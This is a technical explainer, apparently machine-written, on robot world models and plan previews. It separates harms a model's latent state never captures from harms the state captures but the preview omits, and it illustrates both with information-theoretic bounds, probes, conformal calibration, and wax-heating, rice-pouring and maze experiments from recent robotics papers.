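# Harms a World Model Does Not Represent and Harms It Represents but Does Not Show in Plan Previews

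## What a plan preview is, and two ways it can miss a harm

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop if a robot, vehicle or other agent takes a given action. A robot's planning software can generate many candidate movements, use the world model to predict the result of each, and pick the one with the best predicted result. A plan preview is a picture, video, drawn path or text that shows a person what the system predicts its plan will do. Someone who sees in the preview that the robot will knock over a glass can cancel the plan before the robot moves.

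"World model" is a loose term. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found it used for video generators, text simulations of websites and the learned dynamics of robots. At their core, all of these predict the next state from the present state and an action.

Previews do not require learned models. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest in which a fall could make a team lose. Operators inspected a preview of the next motions before risky tasks such as getting the robot out of a car. Such a preview can show a see-through coloured robot playing back the planned motion, with simple shapes marking the coming footsteps. The viewer can also be another AI system. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025), a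 vision-language model looks at predicted images of several plans, rejects those that seem unsafe and can ask for a human if none is acceptable.

A preview made with a world model can show how a plan will affect the surroundings as well as the robot. It can also look harmless when the plan is not, for either of two reasons that a viewer can't tell apart on the screen. The model's internal representation may lack the information needed to foresee the harm, or the representation may contain that information but the picture made from it may leave it out.

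### One planned action, from the table to the screen

Suppose a robot arm has to fetch a plate from the far side of a table, and a drinking glass stands near the route. If the glass is close enough, the arm's elbow will knock it onto the floor.

The chain starts with the world, which includes the glass, its position, its weight, and whether it is full. The sensors pick up only some of this. A camera image and the robot's joint angles together make up the observation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alone contains 150,528 numbers, far more than a planner can conveniently work with.

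So the world model's encoder compresses the sensor readings into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation ("latent" means hidden). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses 192 numbers per image. The planner can take a fact about the glass into account only if those 192 numbers preserve it.

Next come the latent dynamics, the part that computes the next latent state from the present one and an action. In the notation of Maes and colleagues the two steps are

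z_t = enc(o_t) and ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t),

where o_t is the observation at time t, a_t the action, and the hat marks a prediction. To look further ahead, the software feeds the predicted state back in with the next action. For each plan, LeWorldModel's planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples again around those, and repeats. Its score for a sequence is the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a picture of the goal. No one renders an image at any point in this loop.

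A person cannot read the 192 numbers in a latent state, so a decoder turns them into something a person can look at or read, here an image of the table after the reach. The person uses this image to decide. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe the same sequence of encoder, dynamics and decoder, and stress that each can fail independently and that later stages carry early errors forward.

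Video generators fit this scheme less neatly. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classes them separately because they produce future frames without an explicit state that sums up everything relevant to the future. However, most recent ones first compress the video into a latent space and make their predictions there.

### Decoders built in, added later, or absent

World models differ in whether they have an image decoder and when it is trained, which affects how much a picture can show about the model. DreamerV3, which learns behaviour from imagined experience, has a decoder from the start. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), it learns its dynamics by reconstructing the next input, so reconstruction errors help shape the latent state. Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel without a decoder and fit one afterwards, only for visualisation. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes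 the image decoder, which avoids the computation needed to reconstruct pixels but leaves no image to inspect.

Training a world model with a decoder seems to keep more information in its latent state. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares two versions of one world model and reports that robot policies improved more with the version that had learned to reconstruct images. The same paper notes that LeWorldModel planned better without a decoder, and suggests that planning may benefit from a latent state with less visual detail. But the detail a planner doesn't need may include the glass that a preview should show.

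A decoder fitted after the world model is trained cannot change that model, but its pictures are only as trustworthy as the decoder. *LePlanner* (2026) is unusually careful about checking this. In a simple two-room navigation task, its decoder reproduces unseen frames almost perfectly, so a strange picture there is evidence about the world model. In a block-pushing task, the decoder beats a guess of the average image by a factor of only 3.7, which is enough to locate the block but not to treat blur as evidence about the model. In the decoded predictions for a lifting task in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), irrelevant blocks vanish or turn up in the wrong place, and the researchers suspect that the decoder invented the misplaced ones.

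### The definitions

Two versions of the reach for the plate have the same planned action and differ only in where the glass stands. In one, the glass is in the elbow's way and falls, while in the other it is a hand's breadth further off and the elbow misses it.

The harm is *unrepresented* if the world model predicts the same latent state for both versions. It is *unreported*, short for represented but unreported, if the predicted latent states differ but the previews made from them are the same.

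*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves a short proposition that shows why the distinction matters. A safety filter checks a proposed action and replaces it with a fallback if it looks unsafe. If a safe and an unsafe situation share one latent state, any filter that works from the latent state and the action gives both the same verdict, and so gets one of them wrong. Similarly, a decoder produces the same picture for both situations.

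An unrepresented harm can originate at any of three points before the decoder. The sensors may never pick up the relevant fact, as when a cereal box hides the glass or an ordinary camera has to judge how hot a pan is. The encoder may also drop something the sensors did pick up, such as a glass plainly visible in the image. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety literature, points out that a latent state can lose the information needed to predict a hazard and still hold enough for good average rewards or decent image reconstruction. In the extreme case, which Maes and colleagues call collapse, the encoder gives nearly every input the same latent state, because a constant is very easy to predict. Mootz and colleagues separate sensor failures from encoder failures because a second encoder working from the same observation can recover what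 the first one dropped, but not what the sensors missed.

The third point is the latent dynamics, which may fail to carry the glass into the predicted state even when the current latent state records it accurately. Hansen and Wang describe one such failure, in which the predicted next state hardly depends on the action, so a reckless reach and a careful one lead to much the same imagined future. They detect it by shuffling the actions among test examples, which barely changes the prediction error in a model with this fault.

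An unreported harm comes from the decoder or the design of the display. A learned decoder may blur out the glass, or the display may not be designed to show it. The real-robot visualisation in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) draws only the planned paths of the robot's hand, although the same project's display for a simulated pushing task also draws where the block will go. In the extreme case, a thought experiment about a diamond vault, a predictor's internal state represents a theft that its predicted camera view does not show.

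Some failures are hard to assign to either category. In an example from Hansen and Wang, the decoded image of an unfamiliar maze shows the robot and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data. The image alone doesn't show whether the encoder lost the real walls or the decoder replaced them. In such cases, Wang and colleagues sensibly assign the failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and leave the attribution open if the evidence can't identify that stage.

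Neither failure has a standard name. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses "unrepresented" for quantities missing from the latent space. Its main terms, though, are "estimation gap", when observations do not reveal whether something is unsafe now, and "prediction gap", when a failure is visible once it happens but cannot be reliably predicted. Wang and colleagues use "state aliasing" for different situations that share one internal state. Mootz and colleagues call the set of situations that share a latent state a "fiber", and they call a fiber "contaminated" if it has both safe and unsafe members. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for failures at every stage, while *MEND* (2026) reserves "latent hallucination" for predicted states that the real environment could not have reached by the action taken. Most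 of these terms describe what happens before the decoder, and far fewer describe harms that the latent state represents but the preview omits.

### Why a better picture cannot restore lost information

Information theory makes the definitions measurable. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

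Let H stand for whether the harm happens, O for everything the sensors have delivered together with the proposed action, Z for the predicted latent state and R for the rendering, that is, the preview. Write I(H;Z) for the mutual information between the harm and the latent state, and so on. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(H;R) ≤ I(H;Z) ≤ I(H;O).

The world model computes Z from O, perhaps also using random numbers unrelated to the harm. Anyone who has O could run the same computation to get Z, so O and Z together contain exactly as much information about the harm as O alone. Z alone cannot contain more than the two together, so it cannot contain more than O. The same argument applies at the next stage, so R cannot contain more information about the harm than Z.

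All this requires each stage to depend only on the one before it. Hansen and Wang's decoder meets this condition because it reconstructs images from the latent codes alone. A display that draws the planned path over the live camera picture violates it, because R gets information directly from O. A person may then spot a glass that the encoder left out. Such a preview can contain more information about the harm than the latent state does, though no more than the sensors delivered.

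Where the condition holds, nothing that reads only the latent state can restore information the state lacks, whether it is a sharper decoder, a written description of the predicted scene, a warning light or a safety filter. The inequality sets only an upper limit on what a preview can show. A preview can fall short of that limit by any amount, and an unreported harm is one that the state represents but the preview omits.

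### A thousand planned moves

Invented numbers make the ceiling easier to see. Suppose the arm's planner proposes 1,000 moves, of which 100 would knock over a glass. Before looking at anything, an observer who knows this rate faces an uncertainty of

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits

per move. It is less than one bit because "harmless" is already a good guess.

Suppose first that a world model predicts the same latent state for all 1,000 moves. That state carries 0 bits about the harm. A warning system that uses it and labels every move "harmless" will still be right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when harms are rare. Kim and colleagues found this with real robot data, where a camera looked much better at revealing danger when measured by accuracy than by mutual information.

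Now imagine a latent state in which one number is high for some moves and low for the rest, like a flag:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Two thirds of the flagged moves are harmful, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits for each of them. Only 10 of the 865 unflagged moves are harmful, which leaves 0.091 bits for each. The average over all moves is 0.135 × 0.918 + 0.865 × 0.091 ≈ 0.203 bits. The latent state therefore removes 0.469 − 0.203 ≈ 0.27 bits, more than half of the original uncertainty. The gain looks small when measured by accuracy, which rises from 90% to 94.5% if the flag is treated as a verdict.

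Suppose the preview draws only the arm's path, on a blank background, and the harmful moves follow the same paths as the harmless ones and differ only in where the glass stands. The preview then carries 0 bits and helps a person no more than the useless model does, although the latent state holds 0.27 bits. If the designers colour the path red whenever the flag is up, the person gets all 0.27 bits, along with 45 false alarms among 135 warnings. If this flag is all that the latent state holds about the harm, no redesign of the display will reveal the ten harmful moves that carry no flag, and detecting them requires changing the sensors, the encoder or the dynamics.

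As the example shows, mutual information is an average. The same latent state can represent most instances of a harm and miss others, so the two labels often fit individual cases better than whole systems.

### Probes, and the matter of who is reading

The numbers in a real latent state are unlabelled, so researchers find out what the state contains by training a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from it. They collect latent states from many situations, label each one by whether the glass falls or stays, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

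Kim and colleagues use a linear probe to estimate mutual information. They start with the uncertainty about whether a situation is safe and subtract the average uncertainty that remains given the probe's probabilities. Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound, because there may be a better predictor than the probe.

A probe's success is stronger evidence than its failure. High accuracy on new examples indicates that the information is there. Low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes in particular. For example, Maes and colleagues probed PLDM, an earlier world model, for the speed of a robot's joints. The linear probe's predictions correlated with the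 true values at only 0.115, which on its own would suggest that PLDM barely represented joint speed. A probe with a small neural network, reading the same latent states, reached 0.536.

Finding the information in the latent states does not show that the model uses it. This hardly matters for an unreported harm, since the definition requires only that the latent states differ.

The meaning of "differ" is a bigger problem. The latent states of a neural encoder are lists of continuous numbers, and Mootz and colleagues observe that such an encoder gives every recorded image its own value. If any difference counts, the two versions of the reach almost never share a latent state, and nearly every visible harm counts as represented, even when the only difference is in the ninth decimal place and no one could ever use it.

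*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the part of a signal's information that a given kind of reader can extract. It is measured by fixing a family of predictors that the reader is able to use, then calculating how much seeing the signal improves the best prediction they can make. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that measure, an intercepted encrypted message is full of information about the enemy's plans, since enough computation could break the code. The same message contains almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break codes. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

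Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the message far more usable. Similarly, a decoder can turn 192 raw numbers, from which a person can learn almost nothing, into a picture of a glass on the floor. The inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information, so if the latent state has no information about a glass, the picture can show that glass only by chance or because the decoder made it up.

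Whether a harm counts as represented therefore depends partly on what reads the latent state, and two parts of one system can get different information from the same state. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel that had to steer a dot through a door between two rooms. A simple probe of the latent state explained 99% of the variation in the dot's position. The planner compared latent states by squared distance, but beyond a certain range that distance shrank as the dot moved further from its goal. Replacing the distance measure without changing the world model raised success on far-away goals from 26% to 98%. The original planner could not use position information that was already in the latent state, though this was a toy environment and Singh had only one training run per model.

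## A cooking robot whose camera cannot measure heat

Singh's planner failed even though its latent state contained the position it needed. A robot that has to keep a pan from overheating can fail at a much earlier stage, sensing, because an ordinary colour camera does not measure temperature. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a task of this kind with a robot arm and a pan of wax in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the first version of their paper. The current version adds a second task, in which the camera does not show whether a bottle is full.

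### Wax on a hotplate

The arm holds the pan over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets too hot. The wax stands in for food that could burn. A thermal camera records its temperature as brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average above 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C (77°C in the paper's first version), counts as unsafe. Wax this hot has usually begun to melt, so a colour image gives a late and rough sign of the danger.

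To collect data, people steered the arm by remote control through 180 runs, moving the pan only up and down. Kim and colleagues then trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images together. Both models got the same "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which came from the thermal images. The colour-only model therefore had the correct label for every training moment but not the temperature data used to assign it.

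The safety filter rests on a failure classifier ℓ, which gives each latent state z a positive score if it looks safe and a negative one if it looks unsafe. A second function, V, looks ahead. It estimates the worst score the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can, and training pushes it towards satisfying

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a, E is an average over its possible predictions, and γ is a number just below 1. The maximum picks the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst score over time, so a single moment of overheating counts even if everything goes well afterwards. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) use the same construction and take a negative V to mean that the robot will fail whatever it does next.

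Alongside V, the filter learns a fallback policy, which chooses the actions that keep V as high as possible. The filter learns both from futures that the world model predicts, up to 16 steps or about five seconds ahead, while the real arm stands still. In use, the filter allows a planned action if V for the predicted next state is above 0.3. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

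For the test, the arm's normal program held the pan still over the hotplate, so only the filter could protect the wax. With the thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan every time. With colour images only, it lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the lift rate is wide (4% to 39%), but even 39% would be a poor safety record. Kim and colleagues used the best-performing saved version of each filter, so an unlucky training run is a less likely explanation for the failures.

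Oddly, the colour-only filter tended to take over too early, at an average brightness of 0.587, well below the limit, though the brightness varied widely from trial to trial. It then mostly left the pan where it was.

The world model's predictions explain why. Kim and colleagues gave both models the beginning of a recorded run and the actions that lifted the pan, and had them predict the rest. Both correctly produced images of a rising pan, but the colour-only model's classifier marked the lifted pan as unsafe. Its fallback policy was trained only on predictions like these, so it had learned to avoid lifting the pan, the one action that would have helped.

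In a simulated version, a small vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc and cools down once it leaves. In the thermal image, the vehicle gets brighter as it warms. In the colour image, the researchers deliberately made burns appear only after the vehicle has left the disc, just as the burnt underside of toast shows only when someone flips it. With thermal images, the filter drives the vehicle off the disc before it overheats. With colour images alone, the filter keeps the vehicle on the disc, because signs of burning appear only after an exit, and the vehicle overheats without any burn appearing in the image.

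### What a person would see in the preview

On the project page for *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe the output of colour-only models as "visually correct but unsafe predictions". In the preview, the pan rises when the plan calls for lifting it and stays put when the plan calls for holding it. Someone who compares the preview with what the arm then does will see that they match, but this comparison does not check the pan's temperature.

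A warning light driven by the model's own classifier would make matters worse, since it would come on when the plan was to lift the pan. A person might do better by ignoring it, because anyone who has cooked knows that taking a pan off the heat cools it. But the person can learn how hot the wax is now only through the preview, and neither the colour image nor anything computed from it shows this precisely.

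The world model therefore largely fails to represent the harm, for two separate reasons. The sensors do not measure the current temperature, and the latent dynamics predict the effect of lifting incorrectly. The second fault is much easier to repair than the first.

### Putting a number on what the camera misses

To detect a problem like this before anyone relied on the filter, Kim and colleagues used a probe to estimate the mutual information between the robot's observations and the safety label.

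For the wax task, they used 40 runs that the world model had not trained on: 32 to train a linear probe, 4 to adjust it and 4 to test it. They ran the images through the world model's frozen image encoder and trained the probe to estimate the probability that the situation is unsafe from the encoder's output. Because a probe can be consistently overconfident or underconfident, they then divided its raw scores by a single number chosen to fit the adjustment runs. This step is called temperature scaling, but it is unrelated to physical temperature.

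On the test runs they then computed the probe's average surprise. If the probe gives probability q to the answer that turns out to be correct, its surprise is −log₂ q bits. That is only 0.15 bits when q is 0.9, but 3.32 bits when q is 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average of these numbers is the cross-entropy. It equals the uncertainty that truly remains after seeing the image, plus a penalty for every way in which the probe's probabilities differ from the right ones. The penalty is never negative, so

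I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy,

where Y is the safety label, X the encoded image and H(Y) the uncertainty about the label before seeing any image. Dividing the right-hand side by H(Y) gives the normalised information. A value of 0 means that the probe learned nothing useful from the image, and 1 means that the image settles the question.

| Images given to the probe | Wax: accuracy | Wax: normalised information | Vehicle: accuracy | Vehicle: normalised information |
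|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.870 | 0.221 | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| Thermal | 0.969 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.981 | 0.903 |

With the colour camera, the probe's accuracy is 0.870, about ten points lower than with the thermal camera. That is slightly worse than always answering "safe", which would score about 0.90 because only about 10% of the wax outcomes are unsafe, the same share as among the thousand planned moves.

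Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe cases, removes this advantage. The always-safe rule's score drops to 0.5 and the colour probe's to 0.626. If a tenth of the test images were unsafe, the probe's ordinary and balanced accuracy imply that it recognised only about a third of the unsafe images and raised a false alarm on about 7% of the safe ones.

Normalised information separates the two cameras even more, at 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for thermal, because it also accounts for the probe's confidence. A tenth of cases are unsafe, so the initial uncertainty is again 0.469 bits. A colour image removes about 0.10 bits of that uncertainty, and a thermal image removes about 0.38 bits.

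These estimates are rough. The wax figures come from only four test runs. In the simulation, colour and thermal images together scored slightly below thermal images alone, which must be an estimation error because adding an image cannot reduce the true mutual information. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but the gap between the cameras is far too large for this kind of error to matter much.

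The world model also has more to work with than a single image. Its latent state builds up over time, and how long the pan has been on the hotplate is a clue to its temperature. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the failure classifier on latent states after five steps of history. With colour images it reached an F1 score of 0.921 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the best). This score treats "safe" as the category to detect, and safe moments far outnumber unsafe ones, so it can be high even when many alarms are false. The classifier missed no unsafe moments, but it wrongly flagged safe ones amounting to 13.1% of all cases, when only 10.2% of cases were unsafe, so more than half of its alarms were false.

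When predicting 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model and the model with the thermal camera each missed about a fifth of the failures. False alarms made up 14.8% of all cases for the colour-only model and 0.4% for the thermal model. The false alarms did the damage here, even though engineers often treat them as the less serious mistake. A fallback policy steers away from whatever the model marks as unsafe, and that included a pan safely off the heat.

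### A bottle that may be empty

The wax is an example of what Kim and colleagues call an estimation gap, since the danger is already present but the camera cannot detect it. Pouring rice from an opaque bottle involves a prediction gap instead. A colour image clearly shows rice scattered over a table but not rice inside the bottle, so the rice becomes visible only after the robot has spilled it.

Their second task uses such a bottle. A controller trained on demonstrations proposes 16 small arm movements at a time, which together take about one second. The world model predicts the result in eight steps, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill at each step. If any of these probabilities reaches a threshold, the arm stays still. Otherwise, it makes the first half of the movements and plans again.

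One version of the world model uses colour images and a GelSight touch sensor, which photographs a soft pad as it deforms against the bottle. The colour-only version has the same structure but receives zeros in place of the touch reading. For over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only version predicted a spill probability below 20%.

A better classifier would hardly have helped. When a full and an empty bottle look the same on camera, a model can at most estimate how often similar movements ended in a spill in its training data, so its preview would be the same for both bottles.

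### Training with a sensor the robot later goes without

Fitting a thermal camera solves the wax problem. But Kim and colleagues point out that it may not be practical to put every useful sensor on every robot, so they tried using the thermal camera only in training, after which it can be removed. The encoder of this third world model receives only colour images, but the decoder must reconstruct both colour and thermal images. Training to reduce errors in the thermal reconstruction pushes the latent state to keep information that helps to infer heat from the colour images and the robot's past actions.

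The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The first colour-only filter, using the same kind of input, had failed in 17. The input held no more information than before. The normalised information was 0.15, which Kim and colleagues regard as in line with the original model's 0.221. But the share of wrong safety predictions 16 steps ahead fell from 16.7% to 9.8%, compared with 2.4% for the model that still had the thermal camera.

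This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Lifting a pan off a hotplate cools the wax in it whether the wax is at 60°C or 70°C. The original model had this general fact about the action wrong, and training with thermal images corrected it. Training cannot supply the wax's present temperature, which is specific to the moment, if the input doesn't reveal it.

The filter's timing fits this explanation. With a thermal camera, it lifted the pan just before the limit. The filter without one had learned to lift the pan but could not determine exactly when, so it acted over a much wider range of temperatures, usually too early. In a kitchen, lifting the pan too early would leave food undercooked.

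The original model had not learned this from the safety labels alone, although they came from the same thermal camera. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how little information a label contains. Each label is a single yes-or-no answer for one moment, whereas a thermal image shows how heat varies across the pan and changes with every movement.

A model trained in this way can also improve the preview by drawing a predicted thermal image beside the colour one, so that a person sees the expected heat. The thermal image is an inference, though it looks like a measurement. If the hotplate ran hotter than it had in the training runs, the colour images might not show it, and the thermal preview could still show a comfortable temperature.

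Researchers have found the same pattern with touch. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict touch readings from camera images and the robot's own joint data, then replaced the touch sensor with a dummy finger of the same shape. When the robot's controller also received predicted forces, its success rate rose from 26.7% to 86.7% at screwing in a light bulb and from 20% to 60% at wiping a whiteboard.

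Predicted touch images help much less when the camera can barely see the property that matters. In a task of sorting golf balls from ping-pong balls, a camera on the wrist picks up traces of the surface texture, and predicted touch images raised success from 33.3% to 73.3%. From a camera in front of the robot, the texture is barely visible, and success rose from 26.7% to 33.3%, a difference of one trial in fifteen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicted touch makes faint visual cues easier for the controller to use and does not add information the image lacks. In Xu and colleagues' terms, it increases usable information. The rice bottle case resembles the front-camera case more than the wrist-camera case, so a robot without a touch sensor probably has little to gain from predicted touch images.

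### Setting the alarm from past spills

The other remedy changes how readily the robot acts on its predictions, without changing the predictions themselves. Conformal calibration uses held-out examples to set a warning threshold that keeps the expected rate of missed hazards below a chosen level.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) describes how to set the alarm threshold for cameras that look for fire. The method uses n images that contain fire or smoke and were not used in training, sorted by the detector's score from lowest to highest. If the acceptable miss rate is α, then k is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, and the threshold is the k-th lowest score. Any new image that scores at or above the threshold raises the alarm.

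Kim and colleagues did the equivalent with 50 spills and a target of 12%. Each spill's score is the highest spill probability the model gave to the action sequence that caused it. Since 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If a new spill comes from the same source as the 50, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions among theirs, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

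Mootz and colleagues note that the bound holds for any latent state and even for a poorly trained classifier, though a poor classifier typically refuses more safe actions. The sixth-lowest score was 0.24 for the rice model with touch and 0.02 for the one with colour images alone, so with images alone the arm had to stop whenever the model predicted even a 2% chance of a spill.

At that threshold the colour-only robot kept its spills to 14%, slightly above the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to a single dangerous action sequence, on average over possible sets of calibration examples, so the rate in one series of trials can exceed the target.

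When the bottle was empty and tipping it was harmless, the colour-only robot completed the pouring motion in only 18% of trials, against 60% with touch sensing. Lowering the threshold had not helped it distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, and it avoided most spills by refusing to pour from either.

Stricter targets for missed hazards lead to more false alarms. Sandireddy's two fire detectors had false alarm rates of 1.2% to 3.0% when the target was to miss 5% of hazards, and 6.7% to 21.9% when it was to miss 1%. Some images of small or distant fires had a score of zero because the detector found nothing in them. Catching any of these fires would require a threshold so low that every image would set off the alarm.

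An average miss rate can also hide poor performance on one kind of hazard. Under the 5% target, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without fire. Their average was lower because they almost never missed images with both fire and smoke. Sandireddy notes that faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A cooking robot calibrated on a mixture of spills and burns could likewise meet its overall target while missing many burns. The calculation also assumes that new hazards resemble those used for calibration, which may stop being true when someone moves the camera or changes the pan.

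A robot can respond cautiously to something it can't observe without refusing to act. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) had an arm slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how slippery the spatula is, which they varied by covering it with different kinds of tape. Their filter searches the model's possible predictions for the worst plausible outcome and looks for an action that works even then. Failures on the real robot fell from 44% to 13%.

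This method also uses conformal calibration, to set how far a prediction may stray from the model's usual ones and still count as plausible. In simulation, doubling the calibrated limit made the filter far too pessimistic, and halving it made the filter miss real dangers. The method suits hazards that some other action can avoid. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search cannot find an outcome the world model has never learned to represent, and that their guarantee also holds only on average.

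### Hazards that someone had already named

Kim and colleagues chose two small tasks for the real robot arm because they could control how much the sensors revealed. They caution that in more complicated settings it is harder to tell when a latent state leaves out something that matters for safety. They do not offer a general way to supply the missing information or a formal guarantee for the whole system of learned components.

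A more basic restriction is that the classifier, the mutual-information estimate and the calibration all need labelled examples of the hazard, so someone must already know about it. An engineer who suspects that a colour camera gives poor information about heat can measure how poor it is, but would get no warning about a hazard nobody had thought of, because there would be no labels for it.

Agrawal and colleagues loosen this requirement a little. Their filter accepts a picture of the situation to avoid while the robot is in service, without retraining. In one test, an arm sweeping objects across a table kept them out of whichever area the picture showed. A person still has to think of the hazard, and a picture has to be able to show it. A picture can show clutter in the wrong corner of a table, but a colour photograph of wax at 73°C may look just like one taken at 70°C.

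## A maze robot whose encoder discards a visible obstacle

The colour camera could not show how hot the wax was because it did not measure heat. An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows plainly. In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated ball that has to roll through a maze containing a block.

### One block and three filters

The maze is U-shaped and has seven open cells. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts a block in one of them at random. The world model receives the ball's position and velocity, which stand in for readings from a robot's own motion sensors. It also receives two consecutive camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are the only inputs that show where the block is.

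The encoder summarises all this in 192 numbers, and the planner uses them to choose pushes that should bring the ball to its goal. One action is a burst of five pushes. If a safety filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 episodes of random pushing, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

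Mootz and colleagues built three filters that use the safety labels in different ways:

- The planner-state filter is a classifier that works from the planner's own latent state. The world model never learns from the labels.
- For the joint filter, they trained the world model again with an added objective, which was to predict the safety label from the latent state.
- The safety-encoder filter leaves the world model as it was and works from a separate encoder, which they trained on safety alone. It reduces the same input to 20 numbers.

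All three cases use the same planner. Conformal calibration sets each filter's threshold so that the filter should accept at most 2% of hazards.

### Six hundred pairs of scenes

To test whether each latent state keeps information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made pairs of scenes with the same ball position, velocity, goal and proposed action. Only the block's cell differs, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The two versions of the reach for the plate, with the glass in or out of the elbow's way, are such a pair. The researchers tried many ball positions and speeds near the block, found 1,794 suitable pairs and drew 600 at random.

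A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one. The planner-state filter separated none. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, which means 484 needless stops. It accepted the action in both scenes of the other 116, so there were 116 collisions. The joint filter separated 10% of the pairs, and the safety-encoder filter separated 86%.

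The distances between latent states are stronger evidence that the block is missing from the planner's latent state than a classifier's failure to detect it. In that state, the median distance between the two scenes of a pair was 0.0012% of the median distance between dangerous scenes from different pairs. The figure was 1.1% in the jointly trained state and 88% in the safety encoder's. The planner's latent states differed, but by too little for any realistic reader to use. By the standard of usable information, the world model does not represent a collision with the block.

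Mootz and colleagues did not draw previews. But the latent dynamics predict the state from the present latent state and the action, which are practically the same in both scenes. A decoder working only from the predicted state would therefore draw practically the same picture for the collision and the safe run.

The safety encoder kept information about the block in a latent state of 20 numbers, while the planner's encoder discarded it with 192, so the size of the latent state does not explain the loss of the block. The safety labels may not be the only reason the safety encoder did better, because the two encoders also differ in architecture. Adding the labels to the jointly trained encoder, which has the same architecture as the planner's, helped only a little.

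### Situations that share a latent state

Even a better classifier could not separate a pair whose two latent states were exactly the same. This follows from Mootz and colleagues' proposition about shared latent states, which holds because a fixed rule gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The proposition therefore also applies to a warning light, the cooking robot's look-ahead function V and a monitor that checks the model's prediction errors.

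The same reasoning applies one stage earlier, to encoders. Moving the block changes the camera images, so a second encoder can distinguish two scenes that the first encoded identically. But no encoder can tell a hot pan from a cool one if both produce the same sensor readings.

Observing the latent state for longer does not always help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) describes a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's motion but drops the cart's position. Without friction, the pole responds to pushes in the same way wherever the cart is, so a model can predict this latent state perfectly. Two runs start with the same tilt, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the cart 1.5 metres off centre and already moving. The latent states and the pushes stay identical throughout, yet one cart leaves the track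 after 9.0 seconds and the other leaves the opposite end after 1.8. An alarm based on prediction errors would not go off in either run.

Past latent states can help if the missing fact affects later latent states. In the maze, the block affects the ball's speed only after the ball hits it.

### What the missing block costs

Mootz and colleagues measured how much needless refusal a latent state forces by sorting the logged actions into cells of similar latent states and similar pushes. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can stop every hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, the filter must refuse all ten. The overlap is the share of safe actions lost this way.

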